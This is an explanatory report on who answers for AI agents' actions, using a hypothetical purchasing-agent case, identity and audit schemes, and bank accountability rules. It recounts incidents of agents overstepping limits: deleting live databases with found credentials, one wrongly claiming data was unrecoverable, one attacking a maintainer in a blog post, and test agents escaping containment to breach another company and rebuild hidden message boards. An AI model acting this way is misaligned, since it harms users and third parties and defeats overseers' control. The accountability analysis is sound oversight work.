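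The most private option is to prove authority without giving a name, as a cinema ticket does. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, can hide more than the name because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The purchasing agent could prove that 14,200 euros was within a limit its company had signed, without disclosing that the limit was 20,000. This would also help the company commercially, since a supplier who knew the limit might raise its price to just below it.

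Proof without a name works well when nothing is left to settle afterwards, as with a prepaid download. It works badly if the buyer pays later or the purchase could harm someone else, because nobody knows whom to ask. For those transactions, the best default for consumers seems to be a separate pseudonym for each service, with an independent key holder who can reveal the name behind it only under a court order. Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity. A business that buys on credit should give its own name, but its suppliers rarely need the name of the employee whose agent placed the order.

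### What each forum could learn about the 02:14 order

| Fact | Supplier 417 | Head of purchasing | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump maker placed the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent could spend up to 20,000 euros | No, unless there is a dispute about authority | Yes | If authority is in dispute |
| Dana connected the agent | Not normally | Yes | If her evidence is relevant |
| The company had removed the supplier on Tuesday | Only if the company tells it | Yes | If the company argues that the order was a mistake |
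| The sub-agent used version 87 of the list | No | Only if the vendor shares its log | Probably, if the company sues the vendor |
| The agent tends to take the first approved name | No | Yes, from reruns | If a party presents the reruns as evidence |

The supplier can learn whom to bill. It might want to know why the pump maker dropped it, but the law of automated contracts gives it no right to be told.

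The head of purchasing can learn the most, and is the only one of the three who can routinely ask Dana to justify the delegation. But being Dana's manager doesn't entitle someone to everything in the agent's records. If Dana had also used the agent to move a medical appointment, the company should keep that conversation out of the investigation, because it has nothing to do with the order. Storing each task's records separately would make this much easier.

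The facts a court hears depend on who sues whom. If supplier 417 sued for its 14,200 euros, the judge would need to know whether the order bound the company and whether the parts were defective. The outdated list might never come up. If the pump maker sued the search vendor, the list would be central, and the judge might order the vendor to produce the 02:09 entry. Dana would probably have to give evidence about her instructions, so her name could become public even if the supplier had known her only as "buyer-7f3".

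## Where does the link to an answerable person fail in practice?

A court can make a company hand over its records, but only after someone works out which company to sue. That is easy in Dana's case, because the order came from the pump maker's systems with her name in the token. Many agents leave much less identifying information, and after some recent incidents it took days to find out whose agent was responsible.

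### Shortcuts that break the link

In its August post, NIST describes how companies take shortcuts on identity to get agents working quickly. The most familiar is sharing logins. NIST expects people to keep giving consumer agents their passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

Some agents run only for minutes, but the keys they use may stay valid for months and give access to every part of a service. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

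Many developers run agents on their own laptops with their own accounts and access rights, so the logs identify only the developer. The company may also have no central record of these agents for an investigator to check.

Companies often rely on human approval to make up for these failures. But people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

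### How often can anyone trace an agent?

Nobody appears to have measured how often an agent's action can be traced to a person who can explain it. The best independent evidence concerns whether outsiders can tell they are dealing with an agent, which is an earlier step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

| What the documentation showed | Agents out of 30 |
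|---|---|
| No stated practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable identifying details that a website can check | 7 |
| Web traffic made to look like an ordinary person's browser | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not to identify the user behind it.

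Some developers don't want their agents to stand out from human users. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human", and Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works just as a human assistant would. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so a company like the pump maker would have to decide what to tell its suppliers.

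Staufer and colleagues studied documents and did not test the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their developers have documented. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures are nearly a year old.

*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) collects several figures from security companies that bear more directly on this question. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. In its February survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

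Stojan also cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which draws on vendor-sponsored surveys. In those surveys, 43% of organisations used shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 68% could not reliably tell agents from people in their logs. The note is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. All these companies gain if customers are worried, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but the problem is probably not rare.

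### An agent with an account but no known owner

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the code and the account's profile both looked like the work of an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the code. The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

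The agent had its own accounts, so nobody could confuse its actions with a particular person's. GitHub's public history showed what it had done and when, but didn't identify who was running it. Days after the attack, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" and that the agent was still active.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a message that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance. The operator had switched the agent between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act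 more professionally and left it running.

None of this can be checked, because Shambaugh had only GitHub's activity logs. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

Even the operator may not know why the agent turned hostile. Its personality came from a text file that the agent could edit, and the operator could not say when lines such as "Don't stand down" had appeared in it. With a version history of the file, the operator could have seen whether a person or the agent had added that line, and Shambaugh would not have had to rely on probabilities.

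Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account soon became inactive. He received an explanation of sorts, but he could not make the anonymous operator answer further questions or face consequences. This falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it.

### A key left on a laptop

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

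In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process did not make clear which one to choose.

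Railway's system carried out the deletion request because it was authenticated, as it would have done for a person or an automated script. Presumably nothing in the request showed that an agent had sent it. Railway's safeguards were also designed around people. Anyone who deleted a database through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

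The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway published its own soon afterwards. PocketOS could explain why an agent was working on a machine that held such a powerful token, and Railway could explain why one request was enough to delete a database. The agent's written confession adds little to these explanations, because models often misstate the reasons for what they did.

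Crane's early account was also partly wrong. He reported that the backups were gone too, but Railway later recovered all the data and explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. A fast account is useful, but the person giving it may not yet know enough to answer for all of it.

A similar deletion a year earlier was easier to sort out because one company ran nearly everything. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, erased a database of business contacts belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to freeze the code. According to the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using both its agent and its database. The agent presumably reached the data through access the platform had given it.

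Lemkin therefore knew whom to ask. He described the episode on 18 July, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which would have kept the agent away from Lemkin's real data. Fortune (2025) reports that it also developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The agent had told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

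### A company that did not recognise its own agents

Larger firms face this difficulty too. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had logged more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to the police, but it did not know who was responsible.

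The agents belonged to OpenAI and had got out of their test environment during internal testing. OpenAI did not know this either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether it had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

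The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, so the public learned whose agents they were 12 days after it began. The agents had used stolen credentials, and a log entry made with a stolen credential points to the credential's rightful holder.

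OpenAI had records, but Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that its staff each saw part of the problem and understood it differently. A researcher reading a transcript might see odd model behaviour, while a security system might register a suspicious login. Weeks before the breach, OpenAI's security responders noticed agents using a shared software service as a message board and advised that the test could continue. The people who led the later security response did not know about the message board. They fixed the fault they had found, the tests resumed, and the agents set up another message board.

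Outside investigators then had the opposite problem of too much evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so it had to rely heavily on AI to analyse them and could not easily verify the results in the time available. The agreed scope of its review also left out how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. METR could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but it was not asked to judge some of the human decisions that most needed justifying.

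Singh objects to the common description of the agents as "going rogue" because it presents their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions the company created. OpenAI now says it is clarifying who can stop a test and who can allow it to resume. Until a company has settled this, it will struggle to say who must answer for a decision to continue a test.

### Blaming whoever stood closest

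Calling an agent rogue shifts blame from people to software. An organisation can also shift blame to the wrong person, such as an operator, who becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a moral crumple zone. In her comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

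One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. Many accounts nevertheless concentrated on the operators' mistakes. Another of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. When ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made errors, but she objects that the blame fell mostly on them when control was spread across designers, managers and machines.

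Dana could easily end up in this position. Suppose the head of purchasing responds to the bad order by requiring Dana to approve every order the agents place. Nobody fixes the supplier list, and the next bad order goes through with her approval. Because the company can now find a human approver in the log, it may not investigate further.

But the person closest to the machine isn't always a scapegoat. MJ Rathbun's operator was the closest person too, and could have read the agent's posts, changed its instructions or switched it off at any time. It was fair to criticise the operator for choosing not to use that control.

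### Four hundred approvals a day

People tend to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A flight simulation is quite different from a queue of purchase orders, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes Dana would miss. It does suggest that she might accept the word "approved" even with the supplier register open on her other screen.

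The number of requests makes this worse. If Dana has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day, she has

(8 × 60 × 60) / 400 = 72 seconds

for each, with no breaks and no other work. An hour for lunch cuts that to 63 seconds. Suppose a proper check, in which she looks up the supplier and compares the price and the specification, takes five minutes. She could do 96 of them in a day, and all 400 would take more than 33 hours.

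Suppose that eight of the 400 orders are bad. If Dana checks 96 at random and approves the rest unread, she can expect to catch about two of the eight (8 × 96/400 = 1.92). If she approves everything unread, she will still be right 98% of the time. Because reading an order would almost never change her decision, she would need unusual discipline to keep doing it.

Attackers already exploit the same weakness in ordinary logins, NIST explains, by sending someone so many confirmation requests that the person eventually accepts a malicious one. An agent that asks for approval too often can also lead people to approve requests without thinking, even with no attacker involved. NIST concludes that such approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide. MJ Rathbun's operator went further and told the agent to stop asking.

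One remedy is to ask Dana for approval less often. If automatic checks dealt with 320 routine orders, she would have six minutes for each of the other 80. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that already ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a series of actions together. This reduces interruptions, but it has the same weakness as Dana's approval on Monday, which she gave before the agent had chosen a supplier.

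### When an approval makes the approver answerable

An approval makes Dana answerable for the order itself if she was in a position to judge it and to stop it. In practice, that requires four things:

- The request shows the particular order and the facts that matter to it, taken from a source other than the agent.
- Dana has the time and the knowledge to check those facts.
- She can refuse without being punished for it, and a refusal stops the order.
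- She knows beforehand what her approval will be taken to mean.

Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve a purchase from supplier 417, and the request includes a note that the supplier was removed from the register on 17 November. She has six minutes to review the request and approves it anyway. She can't blame the agent, because buying from supplier 417 is now her own decision, and the head of purchasing can ask her to defend it.

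If the request says only "approved supplier, 14,200 euros" and 399 others are waiting, her click is much weaker evidence that she judged the order. She must still explain her part. If she knew for months that she was approving orders unread and told nobody, she must also explain her silence. If she complained and the head of purchasing kept the load at 400 requests, he or she should answer most of the questions.

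Singh describes an approval of the stronger kind in recommendations for OpenAI. Before a test could restart, a safety team would have to assess what the research and security staff had found. The team could demand changes or refuse permission, and the company would have to record the evidence and reasons for any restart. It would be fair to ask a member of that team to justify the decision, because the team would have the information and the power to decide otherwise.

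The audit record can help tell the two kinds apart. It could include what the approval screen displayed, which documents the approver opened, and how long the request was on the screen. A two-second approval of a 14,200-euro order is a sign that nobody reviewed the order. If most approvals take two seconds, the company should change the process, because disciplining Dana for approving too quickly would blame her for a workload that somebody else set.

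## Whom should an organisation name as answerable for each part of an action?

If the pump maker waits until an order goes wrong to decide who must answer for it, the questions will probably go to Dana, because her name is in the token. The company can avoid this by naming people beforehand. Software directories, government guidance and banking rules offer several ways to do that, but they give the named person quite different responsibilities.

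### Sponsors and owners in a company directory

A company that uses Entra, Microsoft's login system, must give each new agent identity a sponsor, but can leave the owner blank. Microsoft recommends that every agent have a party "accountable for the agent's actions, access permissions, and overall security posture". Its guide to these roles defines the sponsor more narrowly, as accountable for "the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions", such as whether the company still needs the agent. A sponsor could carry out these duties conscientiously without ever reviewing the agent's individual actions.

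If something goes wrong, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected, and can disable the agent. Only an owner or an administrator can change its settings or credentials.

The software requires every agent to have a sponsor but doesn't check whether the sponsor is suitable. If the creator names nobody, the creator can become the sponsor, as in Copilot Studio. Sponsors can also be outside guests or whole groups, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors. Every member of a sponsoring group has the same rights, so 200 people could have the power to stop the purchasing agent while each assumes someone else is watching it.

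An organisation also needs an agent identity to attach a sponsor to, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities.

### Duties divided among teams and companies

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, describing it as guidance for organisations (*MDDI's Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*). The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Of these, only the human user can be questioned in person. Under the framework, however, organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

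IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests that within a company, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, where a system drafts sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" remains accountable for using it responsibly and making sure that people oversee it. Other teams assess the risks and maintain the software, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

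The pump maker could use a role like PwC's use case owner, so that one person answers for the whole arrangement. But PwC's specialists see a draft before it has any effect, and nobody saw the 02:14 order before it took effect.

IMDA advises companies to set out each party's obligations in their contracts with outside suppliers, and to reconsider the project if gaps remain. A company that followed this advice would have asked the search vendor about its logs before connecting to the vendor's sub-agent. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

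The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a separate document on AI safety research by scientists, companies and public bodies. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing risk. They want investigators to be able to trace every action to a particular agent, its principal and the permission it held, and they divide the necessary work by type of organisation:

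- model developers supply verifiable information about a model's origin and abilities, and announce important changes to it
- agent developers build the systems that issue credentials and carry proof of who authorised the agent
- deployers set identity policies and check the agent again when its model changes
- cloud platforms tie credentials to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere

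Bengio and colleagues also say that when several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them must keep the records coherent across company boundaries. In Dana's case, the pump maker's agent called the vendor's sub-agent, so this duty probably falls to the pump maker. On that reading, the company can't simply blame the vendor if the 02:09 entry is missing.

Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and nobody has to follow them. They also divide responsibilities only among organisations. They say a deployer should manage an agent's credentials, but not which employee should defend what the agent did with them.

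### Named executives in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime names individuals and has legal force. It has applied since 2016, in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). The authority supervises banks, building societies, credit unions and some investment firms.

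The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) describes a regime in which regulators must approve each senior manager and the firm must write a statement of that person's responsibilities. The authority suggests up to 300 words per responsibility and won't accept a statement that reads like a generic job description. A separate map shows how the responsibilities fit together.

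A bank generally can't protect a boss by naming someone junior instead. In one of the authority's examples, the head of a bank's equities desk reports to the head of wholesale banking, so only the head of wholesale banking can hold the senior role for that area.

Responsibilities can usually be "shared but not split". Suppose two equally senior people run a division, one concentrating on equities and the other on bonds. Each is accountable for the whole division. If someone breaks a rule on the equities desk, the authority can ask both what they did to prevent it, although it may take their specialities into account.

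Under the regime's Duty of Responsibility, a person is guilty of misconduct if the authority finds that:

- they are or were a senior manager at the firm
- the firm broke a relevant rule
- they were responsible at the time for managing the activity in question
- they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take

The authority has to prove its case and says it does not intend to judge managers with hindsight. It does not have to accept the paperwork, and can use emails, minutes and telephone recordings to find out who really ran an activity.

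The regime has no dedicated senior manager for AI, and the regulators have told Parliament that they don't want one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the executive in charge of operations and technology. It also doubts that a manager whose department uses AI could escape responsibility by blaming the IT department.

The main weakness is uncertainty about what counts as a reasonable step when software makes the decisions. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other regulator involved, to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that these findings did little to clarify what the regulators expect. Freshfields (2026) reports that an FCA review published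 in July also anticipated growing pressure on the regime as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

### Can the named person really answer?

Bovens's three stages of account-giving suggest a test for any of these schemes. A person can tell a forum what happened only if they can get the records, and can respond to its questions only if they understand what the records mean. They can justify their own part only if they could have acted differently. And nobody will judge the answers unless there is a forum entitled to ask. A named person can therefore answer for an action only if they have:

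- access to the records
- enough understanding to interpret them
- authority, at the time, to have prevented or stopped the action
- a forum that can question them

A person can obtain the records and come to understand an action after it happens, but they need the authority beforehand, because adding their name to the directory on Friday would not give them a choice about Thursday's order.

A directory entry can fail on any of the four. Suppose the head of purchasing is the purchasing agent's sponsor. The powers Microsoft lists for sponsors don't include reading an agent's logs, and the log entry that explains the order is on the vendor's systems anyway. The head of purchasing might have to ask Marco for one set of records and negotiate with the vendor for the other.

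Someone who becomes a sponsor by default may not understand the agent. A trainee who set it up from a template, for example, might not know that it relied on an outside search. Senior people can struggle too. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the parliamentary committee heard that some managers had difficulty assessing the risks of opaque AI tools. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports objections that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, but the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand them.

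The FCA's position is fair if "understand" means roughly what it means for other complicated work. The head of purchasing should know that "approved" in the sub-agent's reply means "approved according to the vendor's copy of the list", and should be able to challenge an expert who ignores the difference. They needn't know how a language model produces text.

A sponsor may also have the wrong kind of authority. As sponsor, the head of purchasing could only disable the agent, which would have stopped all its purchasing, and could not make the order system check the supplier register. Disabling an agent is also of little use if the sponsor first hears about an order when the parts fail inspection.

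An entry can also lack a forum. If the sponsor is a guest account belonging to a consultant whose contract ended in October, there may be nobody at the pump maker who can insist on a reply. If the entry says "Purchasing Department", a manager still has to decide whom to call in, which the entry was meant to settle.

### Five questions about the 02:14 order

Nobody in Dana's case could pass the test for the whole order, because Dana couldn't change the order system, Marco didn't choose the task, and the vendor didn't know about the spending limit. The company can get proper answers only by asking narrower questions.

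| Question | Who should answer | Evidence needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent have this task? | Dana | The spending limit and the reasons for it |
| Why did its scope not include the supplier list? | Marco | The instructions he received |
| Why was the list out of date? | The vendor, and the head of purchasing for the lack of an update procedure | The register's version history |
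| Why did the model act on it? | The agent's provider, for the general behaviour | Marco's reruns |
| Why did nobody notice? | The head of purchasing | The times at which people opened the order |

Dana should explain why the agent had this task, because she connected it and wrote its instructions when she could have kept approving orders herself. She should also explain why she never asked where the supplier search got its information. The head of purchasing should defend the 20,000-euro limit, because Dana did not decide that it was safe.

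Marco should answer for the agent's scope. He registered the agent, he can read the tokens and logs, and his team could have programmed the order system to reject removed suppliers. He might reasonably reply that Dana gave the instruction "approved suppliers only" to the agent and never told him, but someone who registers software that can spend the company's money should ask what limits apply to it. If he did ask and nobody replied, he has a good answer.

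Only the vendor can explain why its sub-agent searched version 87 of the list on Thursday when the company had issued version 88 on Tuesday. It should also explain why the result didn't show the list's date, which might have exposed the problem. The contract should require the vendor to name a person who will answer such questions. The purchasing department owns the approved list, so the head of purchasing is responsible if the vendor was waiting for a new version that nobody had arranged to send.

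The reruns suggested that the agent takes the first supplier marked as approved. The agent's provider should explain why the agent works this way, whether the provider knew, and whether it warned its customers. If another company supplied the underlying model, the agent's provider is still answerable to the pump maker, because it chose that model. Under the division that Bengio and colleagues propose, the model's developer would have to tell the provider about the model's abilities and any changes to it.

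No person preferred supplier 417, so the company should not ask Dana or either provider to justify that preference. It can still ask Marco why his team didn't find the tendency in tests before the agent went into service.

The head of purchasing should explain why nobody noticed the order until the parts failed inspection. A buyer who spent ten minutes each morning comparing the overnight orders with the register would probably have seen it in time to try to cancel. The head of purchasing could have given someone that job but didn't. If Dana had been given it and had skipped that morning, she would be the one who should explain.

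Dana's name was in the token, but the head of purchasing has more to answer for than she does.

### Who speaks to outsiders

The order was legally the pump maker's own, so the pump maker owes outsiders a single explanation of what happened and needs one person to give it. Supplier 417, an auditor or a court should not have to question Dana, Marco and two other companies to get that explanation.

The organisation should name the head of purchasing as answerable for the order. The head of purchasing runs the activity the order belongs to and could have lowered the limit or stopped the agent. Marco could explain the software better, but he had no authority over what the company bought. Dana couldn't require records from the IT department or the vendor. The finance director can question the head of purchasing at any time, and a court could call the head of purchasing as a witness.

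The head of purchasing doesn't automatically have the records or all the technical knowledge. Marco probably reports to somebody else, so a more senior executive should state in writing that the agent's sponsor can demand its logs and Marco's help. The vendor's contract should contain a similar right. With those arrangements, the head of purchasing would be a good sponsor to name in the company's directory.

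The company might then tell an auditor that it bought from a supplier it had removed two days earlier, that its search vendor used an old list, that the order system didn't check the register, and that nobody reviewed overnight orders. It should also say what it doesn't know and what it has changed. Supplier 417 needs much less detail, but the company can't send it to the vendor for payment. The pump maker can pursue the vendor separately.

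### Passing the blame

Dividing an action into questions could let everyone avoid answering for it. Marco says nobody asked him for a check on suppliers. The head of purchasing says IT was supposed to have built one. The vendor says nobody sent it the new list. All three could be right, and the auditor would still not know why the company had no working safeguard. This is a practical form of the problem Kiener describes, in which many people are answerable and it is hard to know whom to press.

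The pump maker could adapt the British rule that responsibilities are shared but not split. Marco, for example, would answer for the order system, but the head of purchasing would remain answerable for the whole arrangement. The head of purchasing would also have to answer any question that nobody else had accepted, such as why two departments each thought the other had built the check. That would give them a strong reason to look for such gaps before an order goes wrong.

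The organisation also has to write down the division beforehand. When senior managers share a responsibility, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects their statements to record it identically and to explain how each carries it out. A page listing the five questions and the people who have agreed to answer them could be enough for the pump maker.

### One person taking all of it

The opposite objection is that naming a single person creates a scapegoat. Once the head of purchasing is listed in the directory, the finance director may stop worrying about the agent, and everyone else may assume that the person listed is to blame.

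The British regime offers some protection, because it puts senior people in these roles and punishes them only if they failed to take reasonable steps. An example from Addleshaw Goddard shows the limits of this protection. A senior manager approves an AI tool after successful tests, knowing it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result they would have had without it. It fails badly for the other 5%, which with 10,000 customers would mean serious harm to 500 people.

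The firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules, so a manager deciding whether to approve such a tool can't count on being cleared. The parliamentary committee appears to have heard that worries about personal liability may be holding back the use of AI in some areas. The scapegoat objection is therefore a strong one wherever the standard is vague.

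An ordinary company can make its own standard more precise. The pump maker could require the head of purchasing to have someone check overnight orders each morning, to confirm every month where the vendor gets its list, and to have the agent retested whenever its model changes. If the head of purchasing did all this and a bad order still went through, they would owe an explanation but not deserve a penalty.

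Anyone named as answerable should also be able to refuse the role if they don't get the means to do it properly. Suppose the head of purchasing asks for a buyer to check the overnight orders and the finance director says no. The company should record that decision, and the finance director should answer for it. If the risk seems too great without the check, the head of purchasing must be free to switch the agent off.

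### When the named person leaves

People change jobs more often than companies update their directories. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a company sets up notifications, a departing sponsor's agents pass to the sponsor's manager, who may not know about them. The agents keep their permissions. The guide describes this transfer as automatic, but another Microsoft guide lists it as a task an administrator can add to a workflow. A company should check how its own system handles the transfer before a sponsor leaves.

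If the head of purchasing resigned, the finance director might become the sponsor of the AI purchasing agent without ever having heard of it. The director could immediately stop the agent, but would probably not know enough to judge when to do so.

A new sponsor, like Dana's successor, should have to accept the role before the agent places any new orders, and should read the record of past faults first. Bengio and colleagues ask organisations to decide in advance whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation if the agent keeps running after the session that authorised it ends. A company could apply the same policy when an agent's sponsor changes. Fresh authorisation is the safest choice for an agent that spends money.

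An organisation needs a stand-in when a named person leaves suddenly. British banks can use a temporary replacement for up to 12 weeks without the usual approval if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen, which covers a sudden illness but not a retirement planned a year ahead. A deputy at the pump maker should be able to switch the agent off from the first day of an absence.

A new sponsor should have some time to learn about the agent before answering fully for it. When the Prudential Regulation Authority judges what a manager ought to have known, it considers how long they had been in the role and how the handover went. It also lists an initial review of the business as a step a manager might reasonably take. After such a review, the new sponsor answers for letting the arrangement continue.

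The person who left still has to answer for what happened while they were in charge. The British duty covers former senior managers for this reason, but the pump maker may have no practical way to make a former employee reply. The company should therefore keep a dated list of sponsors, so that an investigator in March can see who held the role on 19 November, and record the reasons for important decisions when it makes them. A successor who can read why the limit was 20,000 euros can explain the decision and say whether they would make it again. If the file contains only the figure, there may be nobody at the company who can explain it to the auditor.
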